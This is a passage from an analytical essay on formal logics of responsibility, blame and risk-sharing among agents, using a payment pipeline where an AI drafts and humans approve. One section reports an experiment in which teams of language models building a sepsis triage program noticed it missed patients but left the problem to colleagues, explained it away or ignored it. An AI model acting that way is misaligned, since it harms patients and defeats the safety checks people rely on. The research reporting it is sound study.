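Only the last rule is gap-free in Naumov and Tao's sense, as their theorem requires. But a firm that worries only about making wrong payments doesn't need a dictator. Under the first rule, several people could each have stopped any such payment, though there is a gap when someone blocks a good one. The majority rule does worst on this test, even though it looks like a sensible compromise.

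Having the approvers act in turn can close some gaps. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The team is disqualified unless Ann wears the same colour as at least one of the men. If all three dress independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure, whereas if she chooses last, she alone is responsible.

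But having agents decide in turn does not always prevent a responsibility gap. In Shi's clemency example, if the first of the two to decide refuses, nobody is responsible, regardless of who goes first. The same gap appears in a payment pipeline where everyone must approve and the first approver blocks a good payment.

### Diffusion as a formal property

Diffusion is the opposite problem, in which more than one agent passes the test for the same outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates it with American legislation. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

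For decisions in which agents act one at a time and see all earlier moves, Naumov and Tao prove that every mechanism without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. Having a dictator does not rule out diffusion, which occurs in the legislative example even though Congress is a dictator. For yes-or-no decisions, the two theorems together imply that a sequential mechanism without diffusion also has no gaps, so exactly one agent is responsible for each outcome. By contrast, a simultaneous secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no voter is ever responsible.

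The two-agent result applies to the simplest form of human oversight, in which an AI agent drafts and a human approves. If a wrong payment goes out, both are responsible, because either could have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov show that detecting gaps and diffusion can be computationally hard. They also warn that diffusion leads to circles of blame and to bystanders who leave the problem to others. They may be right, but formal diffusion is also what a safety engineer would call redundancy. Two people who can each stop a harm are usually better than one, and the most direct way to remove the diffusion is to take that power away from one of them, which also removes the redundancy.

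In Naumov's model of the fatal Uber test vehicle crash, the autopilot could have prevented the collision by keeping control, and the human driver could have prevented it by driving properly after the handover. Naumov removes this diffusion of responsibility by redesigning the vehicle so that the human decides when to take over. The autopilot can then no longer guarantee safety by itself, so the human becomes solely responsible. In theory this improves accountability, but it also turns the driver into the moral crumple zone that Porter and colleagues warn about.

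### Teams with assigned tasks

Power alone says nothing about whose job it was to prevent the harm. Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, therefore consider only teams that someone gave a task. They express tasks in ATL and call a team weakly accountable if

- the task is unfulfilled at the deadline;
- the team was supposed to deliver it by then;
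- at some point after receiving the task, the team had a strategy to fulfil it.

A team is accountable without qualification if no smaller team within it is weakly accountable. This requirement is looser than the minimality condition for responsible groups, because only teams that have been given the task can be weakly accountable. If a firm gives C, H and an intern the joint task of stopping wrong payments, and gives that task to no smaller team, the intern belongs to an accountable team even though C and H could have stopped the payments without the intern.

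The article's example is a vaccination project that needs six units of vaccine. Three delivery agents, a₁, a₂ and a₃, can carry five, three and two units. For safety, the organisers give the delivery task to two teams, {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃}, and neither delivers. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call this an accountability void, meaning that there are accountable teams but it is unclear how accountable each member is. Their procedure splits the total accountability equally between the accountable teams and then equally within each team. a₁ gets a quarter from each team, or one half in all, while a₂ and a₃ get a quarter each. These numbers are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total in game theory. If the injection team was to receive its task only once the vaccine had arrived, it is not accountable for the missing injections.

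In the payment example, if C and H are jointly assigned the task of stopping wrong payments, the procedure gives each of them a share of one half. D gets no share because it did not have that task, even though it was the only agent that could have prevented the harm alone. The shares are the same when H blocks the payment and C passes it. The procedure thus fills the void by dividing the team's accountability among its members, without identifying which member failed. This may suit a firm that wants to settle in advance who bears a loss.

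### Do responsibility voids exist?

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be morally responsible when none of its members is. Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980, the difficulty of finding the responsible individual when many people contribute to a result. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 for a "problem of no hands", in which the group is responsible and no member is. Braham and van Hees consider both conclusions hasty and attribute them mainly to a flawed method.

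Much of the debate concerns the discursive dilemma, in which a group votes on the reasons for a decision rather than on the decision itself. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether a supplier is genuine and whether the amount is right, and the firm pays if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| Reviewer | Supplier genuine? | Amount right? | Own view of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | no | do not pay |
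| H | no | yes | do not pay |
| K | yes | yes | pay |
| Majority | yes | yes | do not pay |

The firm pays, although two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't. C could have stopped the payment, but only by voting that the supplier was not genuine, which C believed to be false. H could have stopped it with a similar lie. So whether there is a void depends on whether a reviewer's options include an untruthful vote. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, report no consensus on the case. They prove that voids cannot arise in procedures of this type if the rule that turns the answers into a decision is monotonic, as it is in this example. Monotonic roughly means that a further "yes" never turns a decision to pay into a refusal. Their definition of responsibility considers whether people made their best effort, and their conditions for avoiding voids do not mention dictators.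 The link between closing gaps and dictatorship therefore comes partly from the strategic test.

Braham and van Hees (2018) call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, as when one agent enters the wrong account number and another the wrong amount. According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees proved that, in the discursive dilemma setting, a mechanism without gaps or fragmentation must be a dictatorship.

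### Diffusion as behaviour

In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people do less about a problem when others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in teams of language models in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, with a single agent on the same task. They tested five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

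In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points with the other two models.

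Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the problem but left it to a colleague, explained it away or ignored it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing. This is good evidence of diffusion of responsibility, but not proof. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, and the labelling model had access to the outcome of each run.

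On this task, having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling each coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average score by 26 points, though the gain ranged from 79 points with Mythos Preview to none with Opus 4.1. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the average gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

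The results were weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation. The safety lead alone made almost no difference on average. The lead and the document together closed about 8 points of the 12-point gap between teams and single agents, and the three behaviours explained little of that gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues note that Naumov and Tao make a similar recommendation, to give one agent authority over the outcome, but that the formal result does not predict the experimental one. Formal diffusion depends on which agents could have prevented a harm, whereas the experiment measured whether agents that would act when alone fail to act in a team. The coders could already edit files in a shared workspace before one of them became safety lead. The appointment seems to have changed what they did much more than what they could do, and a concurrent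 game structure represents only what agents can do.

In the payment example, naming H as safety lead would achieve little under the lax release rule, because the payment goes out if C passes it, whatever H does. H would also need the authority to stop a payment, for instance through a block that C cannot override. H would then meet the strategic test for every wrong payment that went out, as D already does, so a change meant to reduce diffusion in the behavioural sense would create it in the formal sense.

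## What the agents knew and could carry out

An agent can meet the strategic test without being able to tell which of its actions would have prevented the harm. Jamroga and Ågotnes give the example of a safe in *Constructive Knowledge*. A banker sets the code and leaves, then a robber comes in and types a code. The right code opens the safe, while a wrong one shuts the robber in the vault. Plain ATL implies that the robber can open the safe, because it allows any function from situations to actions as a strategy. One such strategy is "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know the code.

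To exclude such strategies, the model has to specify which states each agent can tell apart. Logicians do this with an indistinguishability relation for each agent a, where q ~ₐ q′ means that a, in state q, cannot tell whether the state is q or q′. The agent knows φ at q if φ is true at every state it cannot tell apart from q. A strategy is uniform if it assigns the same action to situations the agent cannot tell apart, so the robber's long list is not uniform.

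Requiring a strategy to be uniform does not solve the problem, because the agent may not know which uniform strategy works. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and left. "Type 23087, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it would open the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but not which one. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) separates three claims: the agent has a uniform strategy that works, the agent knows that it has one, and there is a particular strategy that the agent knows will work. The first two are true of the robber, but the third is not.

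Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, distinguish "objective" ability, where a strategy must succeed from the actual state, from "subjective" ability, where it must succeed from every state the agent considers possible. A bridge player similarly needs a plan that wins against any hands the opponents may hold. Responsibility seems to require subjective ability. It would be harsh to blame a guard who didn't know the code for a death in the locked vault just because the guard could have typed 23087.

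The names of actions can hide the same problem. In the payment example, D chooses between "correct" and "wrong", which assumes that D can tell the two apart. If D works from a forged invoice that looks genuine, its real options are to pay one account or another and, like the robber, it doesn't know which is correct.

### What a group knows

For a group, "every state they consider possible" is ambiguous, because the members may have different information. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has three main notions of group knowledge:

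- Everybody in the group knows φ if each member knows it. This requires φ to be true at every state that at least one member considers possible.
- φ is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. This requires φ to be true at every state one can reach by a chain of steps, each linking two states that some member cannot tell apart.
- φ is distributed knowledge if the members would know it after pooling their information. This requires φ to be true only at the states that no member can rule out.

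Suppose a wrong draft is waiting and only C can read it. C and H have distributed knowledge that the draft is wrong, but not everybody knows it, because H doesn't. If both C and H have secretly read the draft, everybody knows it is wrong, but this is still not common knowledge.

Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single notion of group knowledge suits every team. A gang of robbers who can talk beforehand can pool what they know to find the best strategy. If they have to coordinate without talking, each should be able to identify the same winning strategy, know that the others can identify it too, and so on, which is close to common knowledge. The knowledge may even come from outside the group, as when a company carries out a plan its consultants worked out.

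### The payment in two rounds

Suppose now that D drafts first, that C and H then choose at the same time under the lax rule, and that the two reviewers' job is to send correct payments as well as stop wrong ones. The harm is then an *error*, meaning that a wrong payment goes out or a correct one does not. To avoid an error, both reviewers must block a wrong draft, and at least one must pass a correct draft.

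If only C can read the draft, C and H still have a uniform strategy that handles every draft correctly. H always blocks, while C blocks wrong drafts and passes correct ones. This is a strange form of review, because H helps only by leaving every decision to C.

If neither agent can read the draft, each has to treat all drafts alike. If both always block, they stop correct payments, and if either always passes, wrong ones go out. So no uniform strategy works for both correct and wrong drafts.

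In a third version, each reviewer sees half of the draft: C sees the amount and H sees the account number. A fault in either half makes the payment wrong. C has to block even when the amount is right, because the account number may be wrong, and H has to block even when the account number is right. But then they also stop the correct payments. Between them they have all the information, but no uniform strategy works for every draft. (Under the strict rule, where one block is enough, they could each simply block any fault they see.)

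All this depends on the requirement to send correct payments. Without it, C and H could prevent every wrong payment by blocking all payments. A firm that counts only wrong payments as harm will therefore find its reviewers responsible for payments they had no means of checking.

The stricter requirement also means that D can no longer guarantee success alone, because the reviewers may block a correct payment. No single agent now passes the strategic test, but each of the three pairs does. For example, D could have written a correct draft and C could have passed it, which would have avoided an error.

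Whether the reviewers could have read the draft also matters. If C could have opened it but didn't, the model should include that earlier choice. C and H then have a uniform strategy again, in which C opens the draft and decides while H blocks. If the model started after C had skipped the reading, C's ignorance would count as an excuse.

### Responsibility with limited information

Yazdanpanah and colleagues define group responsibility as requiring a minimal group with a preventing strategy, and they also require that strategy to be uniform. But the strategy only has to succeed from some state in the actual run. When a wrong draft is waiting, "both block" is uniform and succeeds from that state. Read literally, the definition therefore makes C and H responsible even if neither could read the draft, for the same reason that the robber can "open" the safe by typing 23087.

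Their example of the poisoned king does not illustrate this point, because the same four groups are responsible whether or not the leaders can see what has happened. Yazdanpanah and colleagues say that two of the leaders, N with poison and W with antidote, are not a responsible group because they do not know what the other two, E and S, do. But N and W could not have guaranteed the king's safety even if they had seen every earlier move. If E withholds the other dose of poison, the antidote from S is enough to kill the king whatever N and W do.

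In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) hold a group responsible for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent it, a requirement they also use for responsibility gaps. In their example, the brakes of a self-driving truck fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car knows that she can avoid a collision by either slowing down or accelerating, but she doesn't know which would work because she can't tell how fast the truck is going. She slows down, and they collide. She had a strategy that would have worked, but Naumov and Tao do not blame her, and they doubt that a court would. If the car were also self-driving and had received the truck's exact speed by radio, it would be to blame for slowing down.

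Formally, a coalition is to blame for φ if φ is true and the coalition had a joint action that would have made φ false, whatever the others did, in every initial state it could not distinguish from the actual one. A coalition can distinguish two states if any of its members can, so the definition uses distributed knowledge. The coalition does not have to know that φ came about, just as a murderer is to blame even without learning that the victim died. The coalition also does not have to be minimal. Naumov and Tao defend this by pointing to ordinary English, in which people can blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that no millennial likes it.

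One of their axioms implies that a blameworthy coalition knew in advance that it would be to blame if the harm occurred. Here "knew" means only that its members could have worked this out by pooling their information.

Gladyshev and colleagues require everybody in the group to have known that one particular joint action would prevent the harm. In a footnote, they call distributed knowledge too weak for blame and common knowledge too strong to be of practical use. If only C can read the draft, C and H are not to blame under this definition. When the draft is wrong, the only joint action that avoids an error is for both to block, and H doesn't know that this is right because, for all H knows, the draft is correct.

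The table compares the definitions for C and H when both have passed a wrong draft. In the column where each sees half, the amount is wrong and the account number is right. The row on common knowledge uses a reading of ATL from *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020).

| Could C and H have prevented the error? | Both read it | Only C reads it | Each sees half | Neither reads it |
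|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform strategy that works from the actual state (Yazdanpanah and colleagues, read literally) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform strategy that works from every state either considers possible (Jamroga and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uniform strategy that works from every state compatible with their common knowledge | yes | yes | no | no |
| Distributed knowledge that one joint action works (Naumov and Tao) | yes | yes | yes | no |
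| Everybody knows that one joint action works (Gladyshev and colleagues) | yes | no | no | no |

The second column counts against the last definition. H can see that passing would release any wrong payment, so H's only sensible policy is to block and leave the decision to C. H does not need to know what C will do with this draft. If both know the rules and that C can read the draft, each can work out this strategy without exchanging a message. The definition excludes the strategy because it requires knowledge of a fixed pair of actions, and C's action in this strategy depends on the draft.

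The third column supports Gladyshev and colleagues' doubts about distributed knowledge. C and H could have pooled what they saw only by talking, which the model doesn't allow. The "yes" in the second row is also misleading. The plan that works is for H to block while C decides if the amount is wrong, and for C to block while H decides if the account number is wrong. Without talking, they can't know which plan to follow. The common-knowledge version gives the most plausible results across all four columns, at least for reviewers who cannot talk. If reviewers can talk, the model should include their messages as actions.

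So far the investigator has known everything that happened and what everyone could see. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call this the viewpoint of an omniscient judge and suggest two alternatives. A cautious judge holds a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, while a credulous judge needs only one such history. Under the common-knowledge version, if the log doesn't show whether either reviewer had access to the draft, a cautious judge would clear C and H but a credulous judge would not. De Giacomo and colleagues' rule for attributing responsibility from a log is credulous in this sense.

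### Knowledge, intention and obligation in STIT

Criminal law distinguishes what someone did from their state of mind at the time. Jan Broersen, who had earlier connected coalition logic to STIT, used this distinction to define three kinds of responsibility. An agent is causally responsible if it brought about the outcome, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it also did so intentionally.

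In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) expresses each category as two formulas, one active and one passive. In the table, [i] stands for the Chellas operator [i cstit], Kᵢ means "i knows that" and Iᵢ means "i intends that".

| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ |
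| Motivational | the same, and Iᵢ[i]φ | the same, and Iᵢ¬[i]¬φ |

The formula ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ means that i could have made a choice while knowing that it would prevent φ. It is the STIT counterpart of knowing which strategy works. The theory assumes that agents know nothing beyond what their own choices guarantee, so C cannot know what H is choosing at the same moment.

Under the strict rule, where C alone can stop a wrong payment, the passive column distinguishes three reviewers who pass a wrong draft that H also passes. A reviewer who couldn't read the draft is only causally responsible for the error. One who read it and passed it anyway is also informationally responsible, and one who took a bribe to pass it is motivationally responsible as well.

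Under the lax rule, however, even the bribed reviewer is not responsible in any of the six senses. C's pass guarantees the error, and C knows this and intends the error. But all six formulas require that C could have prevented the error, and C could not have, because H might have passed the draft anyway. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that these conditions are lenient on blameworthy agents, and leaves group versions of the definitions, which might hold the pair responsible, for future work. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) proposed an earlier version without the condition that the agent could have prevented the outcome. Under that version the bribed reviewer is responsible, but every agent is also passively causally responsible for everything that happens, since the formula for passive causal responsibility is true whenever φ is.

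Ramírez Abarca adds obligations to get from responsibility to blame. The model assigns a value to each history. Roughly, an agent objectively ought to do something if all its best available choices involve doing it. For subjective obligation, the choices are compared across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Blame is greatest when the agent violates both kinds of obligation, lower when it violates only a subjective one, and lower still when it violates only an objective one.

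Suppose that C works under the strict rule and that the draft is wrong, but C cannot read it. If both kinds of error are bad, C objectively ought to block, but has no subjective obligation to, because passing would be better if the draft were correct. Suppose instead that only wrong payments matter and the draft is correct. C then subjectively ought to block, since blocking is never worse and may be better, but has no objective obligation to. Under the ranking, disregarding one's own information is therefore worse than missing a fact one could not have known, which seems right.

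To apply the framework, someone has to specify what each agent knew and intended and how good each history is, and a payment log contains none of this information.

### Strategies simple enough to follow

A reviewer may know everything relevant and still be unable to carry out the winning strategy because it is too complicated. Jamroga and Kurpiewski note that real agents are limited in how well they can observe, act and reason. Uniform strategies deal with the limits on observation, and natural strategies are an attempt to deal with the limits on reasoning.

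*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural strategy as an ordered list of condition-action rules. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the last condition is always ⊤, so some rule applies in every state. A strategy's complexity is the size of its conditions, and the complexity of a coalition's strategy is the sum of the complexities of its members' strategies. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≤k}ψ means that coalition A has a strategy of complexity at most k that guarantees ψ. In a version with memory, the conditions can also describe patterns in what has happened so far.

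When only C can read the draft, the strategy for C and H is short:

- C: if the draft is wrong, block; otherwise (⊤), pass.
- H: always (⊤) block.

If each symbol in a condition counts as one, the complexity is 2 for C and 1 for H, or 3 in total. With a limit of 2, each reviewer could only do the same thing every time, and C and H could no longer avoid both kinds of error.

Limiting how complex a strategy can be does not limit the information it can use. In the basic definition, a condition may mention any fact about the state, so H could use "if the draft is wrong" without having seen the draft. One remedy is to let conditions refer only to what the agent knows. *Representing Strategies* (2016) studies rules of this kind and proves that, under certain assumptions, they correspond to uniform strategies.

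The measure is somewhat useful for human overseers because it captures how much of a procedure they have to remember. A safeguard that works only if the reviewer follows forty nested exceptions is a poor one, and a reviewer who gets one of them wrong has a reasonable excuse. But the measure does not capture time or attention. "If the draft is wrong" scores 1 even if finding out takes an hour of phone calls, while a checklist of ten things visible at a glance scores at least 10. The score also depends on vocabulary, since a modeller can make any strategy look simple by introducing a single word for a complicated condition.

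A short strategy can still be hard to find. Aruta and colleagues use a language model to propose candidate strategies and a model checker to verify them. This gave the right result in 92% of cases on their benchmark, but a reviewer with a queue of payments does not have these tools.

Limited time is easier to represent as limited information. Suppose H alone decides on 100 payments and has time to open only 20 of them. H cannot tell the correct drafts from the wrong ones among the other 80, so no uniform strategy guarantees the right decision on all 100. But for any single payment, H has a uniform strategy that guarantees the right decision, which is to open that payment. An investigator who looks only at the payment that went wrong will therefore find H responsible every time, even though H could not have checked all 100.

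## Probability, risk and shares of responsibility

Every test so far depends on whether an agent or group could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. When chance is involved, often nobody could. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of an advisory agent that chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. Treatment A leaves a 55% risk of death, B leaves 30% and C leaves 10%. The agent picks A and the patient dies. No choice would have ruled out death, so the agent does not count as responsible under the strategic test, even though C carried less than a fifth of the risk of A. The but-for test does not help either, since nobody can tell whether this patient would have survived on C.

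In their other example, the usual definition fails in a different way. A self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and none if it stops at a parking lot. Because stopping would certainly have prevented an accident, the definition holds the car responsible whenever it crashes, even if it only kept its speed. If it speeds up and does not crash, it is not responsible for anything.

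### Responsibility for a risk

Gladyshev and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the harm occurred. Criminal law does the same with endangerment offences, such as leaving a gun where a child can reach it. They define three ways in which a group can be responsible for a risk:

- Exceeding a threshold: the risk is above a fixed limit, and the group could have kept it at or below that limit.
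- Not minimising: the group could have made the risk lower than it is.
- Increasing: the risk is higher than it was before the choice, and the group could have kept it from rising.

As before, everybody in the group must have known the safer joint action, and the group must be minimal. The table uses a threshold of 20% for the treatments and 0.001% for the car.

| Choice | Risk of harm | Exceeds the threshold | Does not minimise | Increases the risk |
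|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no | no |
| Keep speed | 0.001% | no | yes | no |
| Speed up | 0.005% | yes | yes | yes |
| Stop | 0 | no | no | no |

If agents are responsible whenever they fail to minimise risk, the treatment cases come out right, but every car that stays on the road is at fault. The car case comes out right if agents are responsible only when they increase risk, but then a doctor who gives treatment A is not responsible, since even A is better than nothing. This second test also depends heavily on the starting point. A doctor who moves a patient from C to B has increased the risk, while one who starts an untreated patient on B has not, though both patients end up with the same 30% risk.

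Thresholds also have the odd effect of removing responsibility when no option meets them. If the limit for the treatments were 5%, no treatment would meet it, so the agent would not be responsible even for choosing A.

When the payment network corrupts one payment in a million, D can keep the risk that low by writing a correct draft. If D writes a wrong draft and the reviewers pass it, D is rightly responsible for not minimising the risk. Unfortunately, the two reviewers, C and H, are also responsible as a pair for every correct payment they release, because blocking it would have cut the risk to zero. A threshold suits payments better. Gladyshev and colleagues object that legal rules seldom specify a probability, but a firm that pays thousands of invoices has to decide what error rate to accept anyway. They also describe a variant of not minimising that allows a risk slightly above the lowest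 achievable, which would also work here.

All these definitions compare the probability of the same harm in two different states, a comparison that few probability logics can express. Gladyshev and colleagues make it expressible by allowing only a finite list of probability values.

### Probabilistic ATL

Probabilistic ATL attaches a number to the coalition operator of ATL. As *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) defines it, a formula states that a coalition has a strategy to enforce φ with a probability above or below some constant. In the notation used here,

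⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≤d[φ]

is true if the members of A have strategies such that, whatever strategies the others follow, φ comes true with probability at most d. The model is a concurrent game structure in which a joint action leads to a probability distribution over next states.

The advisory agent satisfies ⟨⟨h⟩⟩P≤0.1[X*dead*] but not ⟨⟨h⟩⟩P≤0.05[X*dead*]. Unlike coalition logic, this logic also distinguishes the network that corrupts one payment in a million from one that corrupts every second payment. D can keep the probability of harm down to 0.000001 with the first network, but only to 0.5 with the second.

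Strategies can also be random. In the refund case, where the harm is that C and H pick different accounts, neither agent alone can rule it out. But if C chooses by tossing a coin, the accounts differ with probability one half whatever H does, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≤0.5[X*harm*] is true. Strategies may also use memory, but *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) limits how much, because no algorithm can decide every such formula when memory is unlimited and observation is partial.

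Like ATL, this logic leaves out the strategies the agents actually followed, which are needed to work out how much each agent contributed to a risk.

### Dividing the risk among the agents

Mu and Najib start from those strategies. For any coalition A, let v(A) be the lowest probability of harm that everyone outside A could achieve while A's members keep to their actual strategies. In effect, v(A) is the risk that A has made unavoidable.

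In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes. They crash unless at least one stops. Each car might have failed to stop even if it had braked, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

| Coalition that keeps its strategy | What the others do | v |
|---|---|---|
| both cars | nothing | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
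| nobody | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The Shapley value then divides the total. Imagine the agents committing to their actual strategies one after another, in random order. Each commitment raises the unavoidable risk by some amount, and an agent's share is its average rise over all the orders. With two cars there are two orders, so:

- car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64
- car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24

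The shares add up to 0.88, which is 1 − 0.12. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash if both cars had braked, and no one is held responsible for it. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both shares are zero.

Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better brakes. If car 2's brakes were perfect, v would be 0 for the empty group and for car 1 alone, and the shares would be 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. So a manufacturer that improves a car's brakes increases the car's share of responsibility for any crash in which the car doesn't brake. This is defensible because the car had a better chance of preventing the crash and didn't use it, but the manufacturer might reasonably object.

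With a single agent, the share is the risk it took minus the lowest risk available. The advisory agent's share is 0.45 for treatment A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C, so failing to minimise risk becomes a matter of degree. The share depends on the agent's strategy rather than the action it happened to take, so a car that brakes at random half the time has the same share whether or not it braked before the crash.

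Mu and Najib also consider agents that weigh their rewards against their shares of responsibility when choosing a strategy, and they report an equilibrium in which the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. That result is unreliable because the formulas behind it give a zero probability of a crash when neither car brakes, which contradicts the calculation above. Also, with the stated rewards, car 1 earns more by braking and is safer, so it would always brake.

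### The shares in the payment example

In the actual run, where D writes a wrong payment and both reviewers pass it, nothing is random, so v is 1 if a coalition's choices guarantee the harm and 0 otherwise. v is 1 for {D, C}, {D, H} and the whole team.

Three agents can commit in six orders. In the four where at least one reviewer comes before D, the harm becomes certain when D commits. In the other two, D commits first and the harm becomes certain when the next reviewer commits. D's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and C and H get 1/6 each.

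In a case without chance, an agent has a positive share exactly when it meets the NESS test, and all three agents here meet it. Only D meets the but-for and strategic tests. The shares thus assign some responsibility to the reviewers and more to D.

They also depend on what each reviewer did. If H had blocked the payment and C had passed it, only {D, C} and the whole team would have guaranteed the harm. D and C would get 1/2 each and H nothing. This division is better than the one produced by the accountability procedure for assigned tasks, which splits blame equally between C and H even when H blocked. Under a strict rule that requires both reviewers to pass a payment, the harm would require all three agents, and each would get 1/3.

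On larger panels, a careless reviewer's share shrinks quickly if the other reviewers are careless too. If nine reviewers all pass a wrong payment under the lax rule, D's share is 9/10 and each reviewer's is 1/90.

### A broader harm can mean a smaller share

Mu and Najib's claim that shares are monotone is false. Monotonicity would mean that if outcome 1 implies outcome 2, and outcome 2 is avoidable, then no agent's share for outcome 1 is larger than its share for outcome 2.

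Suppose agent 1 enters the amount of a payment and agent 2 enters the account number. Let a be the action of entering a wrong amount and b the action of entering a wrong account number. Outcome 1, a payment of the wrong amount, occurs if agent 1 plays a. Outcome 2, a payment with at least one error, occurs if agent 1 plays a or agent 2 plays b. Suppose both agents make their mistakes.

| Coalition that keeps its strategy | v for outcome 1 | v for outcome 2 |
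|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| agent 1 | 1 | 1 |
| agent 2 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1's shares are:

- for outcome 1: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
- for outcome 2: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

Outcome 1 implies outcome 2, and the agents could have avoided both, yet agent 1's share falls by half. The Shapley value depends on the differences between the values of coalitions, and here the difference that agent 1 makes by joining agent 2 falls from 1 to 0. The proof wrongly assumes that an agent's share rises whenever the value of every coalition rises.

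A similar case refutes two more of Mu and Najib's propositions, which concern harms of the form "A or B". They claim that an agent's share for "A or B" is never more than the sum of its shares for A and for B, and equals that sum when A and B exclude each other and "A or B" is avoidable. Suppose D alone decides whether a payment is wrong, and another agent picks bank x or bank y to send it through. D writes a wrong payment and the other agent picks x. D's share is 1 for "a wrong payment goes out", ½ for "a wrong payment goes out through x", and 0 for "a wrong payment goes out through y". The first harm is the other two joined by "or", but D's share for it is 1, while D's shares for the other two add up to ½.

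Shares still add up to the total, agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and agents who make no difference get none. But anyone disputing the shares can gain by arguing for a different description of the harm. For example, Agent 1 would be better off if the harm were described as "an incorrect payment" rather than "an incorrect amount".

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, state the kind of monotonicity that does hold, in which an agent's blame depends only on the difference it makes to each coalition and does not fall if none of those differences falls. They restate a known theorem that the Shapley value is the only method that has this property, distributes exactly the total, and treats equal contributors equally.

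Their coalition values measure how much better the result would have been if the members of a coalition had done their best while everyone else kept to their actual strategies. Mu and Najib instead hold the coalition's strategies fixed and let everyone else improve. If only the harm counts, the two methods still give the same shares, because the risk a coalition could have removed is the actual risk minus the risk the others had already made unavoidable. This is a quantitative version of the link between active and passive responsibility in STIT logic.

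Triantafyllou and colleagues nevertheless criticise the Shapley value because it can give an agent more blame for a strategy that performs no worse. In the payment example, when D writes a wrong payment and H passes it, C's share is 1/6 if C passes it too and 0 if C blocks it, although the payment goes out either way. A method without this supposed fault would have to blame C equally in both cases. At least for reviewers, the Shapley value seems preferable.

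They also propose that nobody should receive more blame just because the investigator doesn't know the agents' strategies. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. Suppose the log records that D wrote a wrong payment and C passed it, but H's decision is missing. Depending on what H did, the shares for D, C and H are either 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, or 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Taking the lower figure for each agent gives 1/2, 1/6 and 0, which leaves a third of the total unassigned.

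### Degrees that are not shares

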